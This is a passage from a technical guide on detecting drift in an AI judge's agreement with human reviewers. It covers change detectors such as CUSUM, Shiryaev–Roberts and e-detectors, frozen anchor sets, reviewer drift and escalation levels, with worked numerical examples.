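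A tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length adds only about 111 labels to the delay. Wang and Xie (2022) derive the same pattern for CUSUM in their tutorial *Sequential change-point detection*, where delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the threshold and run length grows in proportion to the threshold itself. A threshold of 1,000 is therefore too low for most teams, because it allows a false alarm every seven weeks and raising it to 7,300 delays detection by only five days. If reviewers take two weeks to return labels, every delay in the table grows by two weeks.

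For a judge at exactly 5%, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 1,000 has an actual average run length of about 1,300 labels before a false alarm. Its delay after a jump to 10% is only around 140 labels, because accounts opened shortly before and after the jump contribute to the total. CUSUM with the same threshold has an average run length of about 78,000 labels, but its delay is about 300.

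Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when both detectors have to use the guaranteed threshold, because its total over all accounts is never smaller than the richest account, which CUSUM uses. They would lower the CUSUM threshold only with good knowledge of the data before the change. For labels coded as zeros and ones, the 5% bar is enough, because replacing a disagreement with an agreement can only lower CUSUM. The worst acceptable case is therefore a judge that disagrees with the human labels exactly 5% of the time, and a team can find the right threshold by simulating one. A CUSUM threshold of 20 gives an average run length of about 1,300 labels and a delay of about 110, slightly better than Shiryaev–Roberts at 1,000. For a weighted loss, the worst case is harder to determine from the bar, so the guaranteed threshold is safer.

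### Two different promises about false alarms

Suppose 100 teams each monitor an acceptable judge indefinitely. If they use the test from launch with a threshold of 20, on average at most five of them will ever get a false alarm. If they use a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 1,000, every team whose judge stays at exactly 5% will eventually get a false alarm, after an average of at least 50 days. An alarm from the launch test is therefore strong evidence of a problem by itself, but an alarm from the detector may be one of these inevitable false alarms.

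An average run length also doesn't limit the chance of an early false alarm. A rule that raises an alarm at the first label with probability one half, and otherwise at label 1,999, has an average run length of exactly 1,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, uses a smaller version of this example to show that e-detectors guarantee more than an average run length. With a threshold of c, the chance of a false alarm within the first t labels is at most t/c. For a threshold of 1,000, the limit is 10% in the first five days and 50% in the first 25. Ramdas also proves that any alarm rule satisfying a slightly more general form of this limit, which also covers monitoring periods that depend on the data, is an e-detector with a threshold.

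A team can use the t/c limit to convert one kind of guarantee into the other for a fixed period. Over twelve 30-day months, the team collects 7,200 labels. To keep the chance of a false alarm over that period to at most 5%, it has to set the threshold at 7,200/0.05, or 144,000, which gives a delay of about 575 labels. The limit depends on the number of labels rather than days, so a team that doubles its audit rate uses up the 5% allowance in six months.

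*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives further evidence that a long average run length is a weak requirement on its own. In one of its examples, a detector can meet any required run length with a worst-case delay of at most two observations, even though no bet can make wealth grow exponentially after the change. The paper also constructs a single detector whose average run length stays within, say, 10% of the target for every acceptable distribution, with close to the shortest possible delay when the target is long. This detector uses a random clock that eventually forces an alarm. The clock is useful for proving how far the theory reaches, but it adds false alarms when the judge is far better than the bar, which an audit team has no reason to want.

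### Why a bounded delay makes false alarms certain

No detector can catch a decline quickly whenever it starts and also have at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

1. Suppose the average delay after a jump to 10% is at most d labels, whenever the jump comes. Then the chance of an alarm within 2d labels of the jump is at least one half.
2. Any sequence of 2d labels that can follow a jump can also come from a judge that is still at 5%. A disagreement is half as likely at 5% as at 10%, and an agreement is slightly more likely, so the sequence is at least 1/2²ᵈ times as probable without the jump.
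3. In every stretch of 2d labels, an unchanged judge that has not yet caused an alarm therefore has at least a ½ × 1/2²ᵈ chance of causing one.
4. That chance is tiny, but it never shrinks, and the number of stretches is unlimited. A false alarm is certain to come eventually.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, show that for a large run length γ, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below ln(γ) divided by the divergence between the new distribution and the closest acceptable one. The divergence measures how quickly the best bet can grow, and in the example it is again 0.0207. They also construct a detector whose delay attains this limit for quantities between 0 and 1, so it covers weighted losses as well as plain disagreements. The limit is accurate only for long run lengths, so actual delays at a run length of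 about 1,300 can be well below 335.

A team can still keep the chance of ever giving a false alarm below 5% if it accepts a delay that grows slowly. Instead of giving each new account 1 unit, it divides a single unit over all future accounts. Shin and colleagues point out this option, and Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest giving the account opened at label s a share proportional to

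1 / (s × (1 + ln s)²)

These shares have a finite sum, so the team can scale them to add up to 1. Later accounts start with less money, so they take longer to reach 20. The table compares approximate delays after a jump from 5% to 10%. Every delay except the one in the first row is calculated from the account opened at the jump.

| Method | False-alarm guarantee | After 1,000 good labels | After 10,000 good labels |
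|---|---|---|---|
| Test from launch, threshold 20 | At most 5% ever | 950 | 8,200 |
| Divided starting capital, threshold 20 | At most 5% ever | 700 | 840 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 144,000 | At most 5% in 7,200 labels | 575 | 575 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 1,000 | At least 1,000 labels on average | 335 | 335 |

Dividing the capital suits a team for which any alarm has serious consequences, for example if it automatically takes the judge out of service. If an alarm only makes people look more closely, a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold between 7,300 and 144,000 seems a better choice. The test from launch is best for a judge that may have been bad from the start, because its single account would still have all its capital when the errors began.

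### Scheduled restarts and sliding windows

A team can also close the alarm test every 30 days and start a new one. Twelve tests with a total budget of 5% get 0.42% each, so the threshold is 240. A jump to 10% at the start of a period takes about 265 labels to detect. If the jump comes about a third of the way through, the account may have lost too much to recover before the period ends, and the next test then raises the alarm. In the worst case, detection takes about 680 labels, more than the 575 that the Shiryaev–Roberts detector needs with the same 5% guarantee.

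Restarts make more sense on dates when a decline is especially likely, such as the day a provider updates the underlying model. The team does not need to know these dates in advance, but it has to reserve part of the error budget for them. If the schedule has no end, the budget for each test also has to shrink over time. For example, the team can give test k a budget of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which adds up to 5% over all tests, but the thresholds then rise and the delay again grows with time. The section on acting on the result covers restarts after retraining.

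A sliding window discards old labels instead. If the team checks the last 200 labels every day, it needs a higher cut-off than the 16 disagreements used in the single test on day ten. With a cut-off of 16, a judge whose true disagreement rate is exactly 5% would trigger an alarm on about 4% of days, or 15 days a year.

Wang and Xie explain that a plain window average also detects changes less efficiently than CUSUM, because it does not search for the date of the change. Five days after a jump, half of the last 200 labels still come from the good period, which weakens the evidence of a change. A detector that searches within the window can come close to the shortest possible delay, but the number of labels in the window must be at least ln(γ) divided by the smallest divergence of interest. For a run length γ of 1,000, the window needs at least 335 labels for a rise from 5% to 10%, and about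 1,200 for a rise to 7.5%.

A window-limited CUSUM estimates the new rate from a window of recent labels but still accumulates evidence by the usual recursion. It needs a shorter window than a test that uses only the labels in its window, because estimating a rate takes fewer labels than proving that it has changed. Windows mainly save memory and computing time, and neither is scarce at 20 labels a day. In an audit, they are probably most useful for a chart that reviewers can read at a glance, while a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts detector raises the alarm.

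### Backward confidence sequences

The detectors so far need a bar for acceptable performance, but some teams don't have one and only want to know whether the judge has become worse than it used to be. They could compute a confidence sequence and raise an alarm when two of its intervals no longer overlap. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that this keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm at the chosen level. However, the intervals after a change are still computed from all the old labels, so the delay in detecting the change grows roughly with the square root of the length of the good record.

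Their remedy is a second confidence sequence that runs backward. After each new label, the team computes this sequence by working back from that label, so some of its intervals use only recent labels. The detector raises an alarm when the forward and backward sequences have no value in common. To detect only declines, the team compares an upper limit from the forward sequence with a lower limit from the backward one.

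If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. The usual α of 5% guarantees an average of only 8.5 labels, and guaranteeing 1,000 requires an α of about 0.05%. Once there are enough labels from before the change to estimate the old rate well, the upper bound on the average detection delay no longer grows with the length of the record. In one simulated run, the mean of normally distributed data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after observation 800, and the alarm came at observation 1,264.

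Without a bar, detecting a decline can take many labels when disagreements are rare. After 1,000 labels with 50 disagreements, a forward sequence with an α of 0.05% still allows rates up to about 8.5%. Detecting a rise to 10% then takes several thousand labels, whereas a jump to 30% would be clear after about 60. Backward sequences therefore suit large changes or audits with the budget for many labels. They can also raise an alarm when a judge's disagreement rate rises from 1% to 4%, which is a real decline but still acceptable in the running example. The point where the two sequences are furthest apart is an estimate of when the change happened, so reviewers can start looking there. Shekhar and Ramdas have no proof that this estimate is accurate, but it worked well in their simulations.

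Saha and Ramdas build an e-detector for the same situation. For every candidate rate, they run a Shiryaev–Roberts detector to test whether the rate has always had that value. They raise an alarm only when the smallest detector total reaches the threshold, because no constant rate can then explain the data. When the change comes late, the detection delay is close to the shortest possible.

They also show that without a bar, limiting the chance of ever giving a false alarm makes the expected delay infinite. Any new rate could also have been the judge's rate from the beginning, and in that case the detector must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. It therefore has some chance of never detecting a real change. Their version with divided starting capital guarantees only that a late change will very probably be detected within a certain number of labels.

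*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies a similar rule to models that predict which homeowners will repay a mortgage early. Every month, the rule starts a new confidence sequence for the strength of the link between predictions and outcomes. It raises an alarm when the sequences have no value in common, and the average time before a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 20 months. Monitoring of a model left unchanged since 2015 began in January 2016, and the rule signalled a weaker link in April 2018. A test with a fixed start never reached its threshold, but it tested whether the link had fallen below a set minimum, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of restarting. In simulations with a constant link over 144 months, only about 6% of runs gave an alarm, so false alarms were much rarer than the guarantee allows.

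### Slow drift

Researchers calculate change detectors' delays by assuming a sudden decline, but a judge's agreement may decline gradually. Suppose the disagreement rate rises steadily from 5% to 10% over 2,000 labels, or 100 days. The fixed bet aimed at 10% gains money on average only once the rate passes 7.2%, on day 45. The account opened that day reaches 1,000 around day 88, when the rate is already 9.4%.

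If the drift stops at 7%, this bet keeps losing on average, and only a chance run of disagreements would cause an alarm. A bet aimed at 7% takes about 1,840 labels, or 92 days, to reach 1,000. The team can split each new account between the two bets, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Splitting adds about 34 labels to the delay after a jump to 10% and about 180 after a rise to 7%.

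Shin and colleagues' basketball example allows for rates that vary from game to game. They followed the Cleveland Cavaliers' score differences over eight seasons and looked for a rise in the average from at most −1 to more than 1 point per game. With a threshold of 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. But the improvement was large, so the example gives little indication of how quickly the method would detect a slight drift.

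Methods that compare recent labels with other fairly recent ones are the worst at detecting gradual drift. In the 100-day example, the average rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points from one 30-day period to the next. The standard error of the difference between two periods is about 1.4 points, so a monthly comparison would usually miss the rise, even as the judge went from acceptable to unacceptable. Restarted tests and e-detectors with a fixed 5% bar don't have this weakness, because the bar doesn't move with the recent labels. Backward sequences still use the oldest labels, but when the decline is gradual, their limit on the detection delay no longer applies and the estimated date of the change has no clear meaning.

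## Telling a changed judge from changed cases or changed human standards

The disagreement rate can rise because of a change in the judge, the cases or the people who label them. To help separate these causes, the current judge can rescore old cases, and reviewers can relabel them without knowing that they are repeats. Rescoring is cheap and takes a day or two, but relabeling can take weeks.

### What each cause leaves in the data

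Suppose a detector raises an alarm because disagreement has gone from 5% to 10%. The new labels can't explain the rise by themselves, because all three causes have the same effect on them. The old cases are more informative:

| What changed | Judge's verdicts on old cases | Reviewers' labels on old cases | Disagreement on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Change | Stay the same | Rises |
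| The cases | Stay the same | Stay the same | Rises |
| The reviewers or their guidelines | Stay the same | Change | Rises |

Unlike Kleinkop and colleagues, Li uses the term "judge drift" only for a change in the judge itself.

Checking a dated log is often quicker than any test. With each label, the team can store the judge's model and prompt version, the topic and the reviewer. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) also recommends recording which version of the policy was in force when each case was scored. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), a study of practitioners, reports that labels drift when team members leave or the labelling procedure changes. A log can still miss a change on the provider's side. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) points out that a vendor can update a model while keeping its name.

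A change in the mix of topics is the easiest change in cases to recognise. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 15% of cases in one difficult topic and 3% of all others. If the difficult topic makes up a sixth of the stream, the overall disagreement rate is 5%. If its share grows to seven twelfths, the overall rate rises to 10%, even though the rate within each topic is unchanged. Recomputing the average with the old shares brings it back to 5%. If a recomputed rate is still high, something has changed within the topics as well.

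### Scoring a frozen set of cases again

Li designed the anchor method, published in June 2026, for teams that use judges to monitor a product. A cheap judge scores every item, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a main test raises an alarm when quality seems to have dropped. A stricter judge lowers the scores just as a worse product does, so Li adds a second test:

1. Before launch, the team sets aside an anchor set of cases with human labels and keeps it out of the main test.
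2. The launch judge scores every anchor. The team records the average gap between these scores and the human labels, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the baseline q₀.
3. While the judge is in use, its current version scores a randomly drawn anchor again at a fixed rate, for example after every fifth case.
4. Each new gap g updates two betting accounts, one for a rise in the average gap and one for a fall.

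The accounts are e-processes, and each gap multiplies them by

1 + λ(g − q₀) and 1 + λ(q₀ − g)

where the bet λ depends only on earlier gaps. For an unchanged judge the average gap over the anchors is q₀, so neither account grows on average. With R quality scores there are 2R accounts, and the threshold for an error budget of α is 2R/α. Li used five scores and a budget of 10% on one dataset, which gives a threshold of 100.

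For a pass-or-fail judge, g can be 1 if the current verdict differs from the stored human label and 0 if it matches. If the launch judge disagrees with the labels on 10 of 200 anchors, q₀ is 5%. This baseline has no sampling error because the test concerns only these 200 cases.

The baseline is exact only if an unchanged judge always gives the same answer to the same case. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI judges score the same 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. About 8% of the variation in scores came from a judge scoring the same essay differently on different attempts. An adaptive bet can eventually turn a small error in the baseline into a false alarm, so scoring each anchor several times at launch is safer. Li's experiments replayed stored scores, so they did not include this noise.

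### Why only the judge can move the anchors

An anchor's gap depends on the case, its human label and the current judge. The team has frozen the case and the label, so the gap can change only if the judge does. New cases, however difficult, never enter the calculation. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever flagging an unchanged judge as changed is therefore at most α.

A team also has to freeze anything else the judge consults. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges at Meta that check an agent's answers against a merchant's catalogue and written procedures. If the merchant changes its delivery times, a correct verdict on an old conversation can change even though the judge has not. Meta keeps this evidence in a single versioned store. A team with such a store can give the judge the original version whenever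 the judge rescores an anchor.

An alarm from the anchors shows that the judge has changed, but the judge can also change without triggering one. An update that changes 5% of verdicts would almost certainly affect at least one of 200 randomly chosen anchors. An update that changes 1% of verdicts has a 13% chance of affecting none of them, and scoring the same anchors more often would not help. The anchors also can't distinguish harder cases from a new human standard, because neither affects the frozen cases and labels.

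### From two alarm times to a verdict

Li's rule combines the two alarm times using a guard window, a waiting period of W cases after the main alarm:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test has not done so by the end of the window, the verdict is "system", meaning that the product or its cases changed.
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the window closes, the verdict is "judge".

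When the judge and the product both change, the intended verdict is "judge", because the team can't draw conclusions about the product from a changed judge's scores until it has set a new baseline.

If the judge has changed, the rule wrongly blames the system when

T(main) + W < T(anchor)

where the two T's are the alarm times. A wider window, a larger anchor set and more frequent scoring all make this less likely. A wider window delays a "system" verdict but does not raise the limit on falsely blaming the judge, because that limit already covers the whole stream.

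In the running example, scoring an anchor after every fifth verdict gives 400 scores a day. As with human labels, catching a late change requires a change detector. A Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 146,000 guarantees an average of at least a year before a false alarm. If an update raises disagreement on the anchors from 5% to 10%, the alarm takes about 575 scores, or a day and a half. The detector on human labels takes about 22 days with the same one-year guarantee, so the anchor alarm should nearly always come first.

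### Li's experiments

In Li's own experiments the main test was much faster because, in the main configuration, a strong AI judge immediately supplied the test's reference scores for 30% of the items. Li used two datasets of 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains assistant answers with human scores for five qualities, and TL;DR contains summaries with human scores for four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change after the 300th, and Li ran every condition 60 times with a 10% error budget for each test.

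For a real version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The average score on a quality rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection depended heavily on the anchors:

| Anchors | How often the judge scored one | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | After every 20 items | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | After every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
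| 200 | After every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With the largest anchor budget, the median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. None of these judge changes led to a "system" verdict, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the main test looked only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores and could trigger the main alarm. Li told the same model to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The table shows how many of 120 runs wrongly ended in a "system" verdict. The judge changed in every run, and the product also became worse in half of them.

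| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR, so the anchor alarm came sooner there, after a median of 205 items instead of 370.

With too few anchors, the rule can explain a change wrongly, which can be worse than missing it. Li also simulated a judge whose scores dropped by 0.25. With 50 anchors and one score after every 20 items, the verdict was "system" in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, although only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and a score after every five items, the verdict was "system" in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and five of the TL;DR runs.

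The rule rarely returned "judge" when the judge had not changed. With the larger anchor set, it did so on both datasets in 2 of 60 runs with no change and 2 of 60 runs in which only the product became worse.

### Simpler detectors and pooled monitors

Li compared the anchor test with two older methods on the same anchor scores. After every score, the rolling z-test checks at the 5% level whether the average of recent scores differs from the baseline, with no correction for repeated looks. The Page–Hinkley test accumulates deviations from the baseline, much as CUSUM does. Li set its threshold using 60 other streams that contained no change.

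| Method | False alarms, HelpSteer2 / TL;DR | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Anchor e-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The anchor test's detection rate on HelpSteer2 is 97% instead of 100% because alarms raised before the change don't count as detections. The z-test's detection rates mean little, since it also raised alarms on most streams in which nothing had changed. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms but missed most of the subtle version changes.

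Pooling topics can hide a decline in one of them. In another experiment, Li lowered the quality of HelpSteer2 answers in one topic and compared a monitor that pooled all topics with one that tested each topic separately. For a mild decline, the pooled monitor never raised an alarm, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items. The separate tests detected the decline in 73% of runs. For a severe decline, the pooled monitor raised an alarm in 42% of runs and the separate tests in 95%. Li's anchor test also pools all topics, so it may be slow to detect an update that affects only one.

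These results support the logic of the method better than its practical performance. Li, the only author, tested the method on simulated streams, not on a live deployment, and created the product declines artificially from items that the cheap judge overrated. The main monitor also used a stronger model as its reference, so the experiments don't show how the rule works when the main test waits for human labels.

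### What an average gap can miss

In Sunkavalli's essay study, all five changes of judge version shifted the average score, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Three made the judge stricter and two made it more lenient. Comparing both versions on the same 20 essays detected four of the shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift required about 100 essays. This comparison needs no human labels because it uses only the judge's scores. However, Sunkavalli used an ordinary paired t-test, whose 5% false-positive rate holds for one planned comparison but not for checks repeated every week.

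A new version can also change individual verdicts without moving the average much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three pairs of open models on research proposals. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The newer Gemma model was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average shift was small.

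The same can happen with pass-or-fail verdicts. If the old and new judges each disagree with people on 10 of 200 anchors, but on different ones, the disagreement rate stays at 5% although 20 verdicts have changed. A team should also count changed verdicts. If the judge's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the team has to compare that count with the number of changes an unchanged judge would produce.

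Zhang and Yang also found that anchors can exaggerate a change. The newer Gemma model was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a set that included proposals chosen to be clean or flawed, but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, a difference that could have been due to chance. A random sample of live cases gives a better estimate of an update's effect, though a few deliberately difficult anchors can help detect it.

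### New reviewers and overlapping labels

A new reviewer can raise the disagreement rate without any change in the judge or the cases. Suppose reviewer A does all the labelling and disagrees with the judge on 4% of cases. A stricter reviewer, B, then takes over half the labelling and disagrees with the judge on 10%. The overall rate rises to 7%, but A's rate is still 4%, which shows that the increase came from adding B.

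Zhang and Esposito measured this effect on 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. A reviewer who joined in May 2026 scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the existing reviewer. The raw scores showed almost no trend between March and August, but the scores adjusted for reviewer rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. The study measured an agent rather than a judge, but a change of reviewers would distort an audit of a judge in the same way.

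A single correction for strictness would not have worked, because the newer reviewer was much harsher about delays in the conversation, nearly agreed with the other reviewer about frozen video, and flagged fewer critical failures. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer work on all the batches. This reveals differences between reviewers, but if they all gradually become stricter together, overlap alone can't distinguish that from a change in the agent.

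Annotators should also make overlapping labels close together in time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three people labelling 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that annotators labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The study was observational, so the delay may not have caused the whole difference.

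### Blind relabelling of old cases

To find a shift common to all reviewers, the team can mix old cases into the normal queue, without the earlier labels or any sign that they are repeats. Some labels will change even if the standard stays the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators each received 80 hidden repeats and gave 61 and 67 of them the same label as before. In a later batch, the second annotator also labeled 10.0% of one group of items "annoying", up from 5.6%. But only two of that annotator's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few changes to confirm a new standard.

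The direction of the changes separates noise from a shift. If the standard is the same and both rounds use the same labelling procedure, a change from accept to reject is as likely as the reverse. Suppose reviewers relabel 100 old cases and change 12 labels, 11 of them from accept to reject. The uniform mixture from the section on confidence sequences, applied to a fair coin, then has a wealth of

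2¹² / (13 × 12) = 26

which is above the threshold of 20. With seven changes in one direction and five in the other, the wealth would be only 0.4. The comparison is unfair if a panel gave the old labels and one person gives the new ones, or if the team chose the old cases because of their labels.

This check is slow when the shift is modest. If reviewers change 2% of labels in each direction by chance, and a stricter standard makes them reject another 5% of cases, even the best fixed bet needs about 200 relabelled cases, which takes 100 days at two a day. A team that waits for a main alarm and then uses all 20 daily labels for relabelling could finish in ten days, but would have no new audit labels during that time.

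Inconsistent reviewers also limit what a team gains from tuning a judge to old labels. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. Agreement between the two ratings was moderate, at 0.59 where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance. A system tuned to the first round of ratings then seemed to select better ideas, but the gain disappeared after a correction for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

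If relabelling is impossible, a frozen judge can serve as the fixed reference. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) compared human reviews of conference papers from 2018 to 2025 with machine reviews that one model family produced within a few months from a single prompt. The link between complex wording and higher scores disappeared in the human reviews but stayed almost constant in the machine reviews. This suggests that the reviewers changed, provided changes in the papers would have moved both links in the same direction. An audit team can make this comparison only if it can still run the old judge. Sunkavalli lost access to one model partway through the study when the provider restricted it.

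### Keeping the anchors useful

Anchors lose their value if the judge learns the answers. This can happen if the team uses the anchors for retraining or as prompt examples, or if a provider trains on the text it receives. Zhang and Yang found that the newer of two Qwen models could identify 29% of the research proposals, and the older one 12%. This is a reason to avoid public datasets as anchors, although recognition doesn't prove that a model trained on a text.

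A reserve of labelled cases the judge has never seen, from the same period as the anchors, makes leakage easier to detect. If a retrained judge disagrees with people on 4 of 200 anchors but 16 of 200 reserve cases, the team should no longer trust the anchors. The team can use each reserve case this way only once if the provider may keep the text.

Anchors also become outdated as the product changes. An update might harm the judge's performance only on a type of case that did not exist when the team chose the anchors. The anchor test would then not raise an alarm, and Li's rule would attribute the change to the cases. The team can replace the anchors without extra labelling, since ten days of the audit's random labels make a new set of 200. A labelled case can become an anchor after it has entered the main test, because each test's guarantee holds separately. The new set needs its own baseline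 and its own share of the error budget.

Frequently replacing the test cases can hide a slow decline, just as repeatedly resetting a launch baseline can. Luo and Gao regularly renew the cases used to test reviewers, but keep a separate, static set with expert labels for testing new versions of the judge. They also add unannounced cases with known answers to the reviewers' queue, and a drop in accuracy can lead to checks of both the reviewers and the judge.

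Planned guideline changes also require new anchor labels. If a team retunes its judge to match revised guidelines, as Kong and colleagues do at Netflix, but keeps the old anchor labels, a judge that correctly follows the new guidelines will appear to have gotten worse. The team should therefore relabel the anchors and measure a new baseline before restarting the anchor test.

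## Acting on the result: clearance, escalation, retraining and restart

Before the first label arrives, the team should write down what it will do with the judge and how much evidence each action requires. Otherwise the team can easily find a reason to wait when the evidence comes in. An alarm shows that the judge disagrees with people too often, but not that retraining would help. Any repair also produces a different judge, which needs its own test.

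### Three levels of alarm

In the running example, the team could attach an action to each of three levels of alarm wealth:

| Alarm wealth | Action | Chance of ever doing this to an acceptable judge | Disagreements needed in 100 labels | Average labels at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Label 60 cases a day instead of 20 | At most 20% | 10 | 78 |
| 20 | Send the judge's doubtful cases to people | At most 5% | 12 | 145 |
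| 100 | Suspend the judge | At most 1% | 14 | 223 |

Ville's inequality gives the limits of 1/5, 1/20 and 1/100 in the third column. All three actions depend on the same account, so the team doesn't have to divide an error budget among them. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives the same 1/100 limit for a wealth of 100, with retraining as a possible response.

The extra labels at the first level make the later decisions come sooner. A judge with a 10% disagreement rate needs about 145 more labels on average to go from a wealth of 5 to 100. That takes about seven days at 20 labels a day but less than two and a half at 60. The guarantee still holds because the labelling rate depends only on past wealth. (An estimate of the average rate over all verdicts has to weight the labels for the change, as the section on choosing cases explains.)

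Li raises the labelling rate continuously instead of in steps:

π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × W/c

Here π₀ is the normal labelling rate, W is the current wealth and c is the alarm threshold, and π can't exceed 1. With a normal rate of 1% and a threshold of 100, a wealth of 5 would already require 119 labels a day. Li's extra labels came from a strong AI judge, which made them affordable. The method detected local declines in quality at 21% to 28% of the cost of having the strong judge score everything, but it was slower than labelling at a higher fixed rate. On the faintest declines, it did no better than a fixed rate of the same cost. Human reviewers can't increase their output this freely, so raising the labelling rate in steps is more practical.

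The second level lowers the judge's disagreement rate on the cases it still decides only if its errors are concentrated in its doubtful cases. The judge in the late-labels example disagrees with people on 55% of the doubtful tenth of cases and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. If people take over all the doubtful cases, the judge's rate on the remaining cases is an acceptable 5%, but people must decide 200 cases a day, ten times the normal audit workload. A team that can take over only 20 cases a day removes at most 20 of the day's 200 disagreements.

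High agreement can require leaving many cases undecided. On the summarisation task in *Trust or Escalate*, the judges decided 78% of cases when the target was 80% agreement with people, 56% when it was 90%, and 29% when it was 95%. If a model's confidence was too low, the case went to a stronger model, and the system abstained only if the strongest model's confidence was also too low. The probability a model assigned to its own verdict was a poor measure of confidence. For GPT-4 Turbo on a set of chatbot answers, it differed from the actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average. The gap fell to about 10 points when the model imitated several human annotators from examples and confidence was based on how well the imitations agreed.

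During this second stage, the judge should keep giving hidden verdicts on the cases people have taken over, and the random audit should keep drawing from all cases. Otherwise the account no longer measures the original disagreement rate, and a wealth of 100 loses its stated meaning.

Suspending the judge requires a fallback, because 20 human labels a day can't replace 2,000 verdicts. The team can return to an earlier version of the judge, refuse every request by default or switch the feature off. Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that handing the decisions to users may be worse than keeping a mediocre judge.

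To catch a late decline, the team can attach the same actions to a Shiryaev–Roberts detector. Keeping the three limits at 20%, 5% and 1% over 7,200 labels requires thresholds of 36,000, 144,000 and 720,000.

### Setting the levels from costs

*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) replaces the usual error rates with losses and considers several actions of increasing strength. An ordinary 5% test then corresponds to a false rejection that costs 20 times the expected loss one is willing to accept. The same idea gives a simple rule for the levels. If a needless action costs C and the team accepts an expected loss of ℓ from it, the threshold is

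c = C/ℓ

An acceptable judge triggers the action with probability at most ℓ/C, so the expected loss is at most ℓ. Suppose needless extra labelling wastes 10 hours of work, a needless handover 40 hours and a needless suspension 200 hours. With ℓ = 2 hours, the thresholds C/ℓ are 5, 20 and 100. The expected total loss from needless actions is then at most 6 hours, however long the audit runs.

This rule does not account for the harm from acting late. Raising the suspension threshold from 20 to 100 adds about 78 labels, or four days at the normal labelling rate. At 2,000 verdicts a day, a judge with a 10% error rate makes about 400 more errors in that time than one with a 5% error rate. If each error creates more than half an hour of work, the delay creates more than the 200 hours of work that a needless suspension would, and the team should consider a lower threshold.

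Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, weighs both costs directly. A team should retrain when

P(shift) > cost of needless retraining / cost of leaving a stale model in place

In one of the article's examples, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. Katz recommends doubling and halving the cost estimates to see whether the decision changes.

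This formula needs a probability, and converting wealth into one requires a prior. Suppose one judge in ten is bad, with a disagreement rate of 10%, and the others have a rate of 5%. With the fixed bet, a wealth of 5 then means a 36% probability that the judge is bad, a wealth of 20 means 69%, and a wealth of 100 means 92%. If half of all judges were bad, the same three levels would mean 83%, 95% and 99%. The cost rule based on Ville's inequality needs no prior.

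### Clearance, and why no alarm is not enough

The team clears the judge when the fixed clearance bet reaches a wealth of 20. At a 5% rate, this takes about 180 labels on average, or nine days. A judge at 7% needs about 1,700 labels, and one at 8% may never be cleared.

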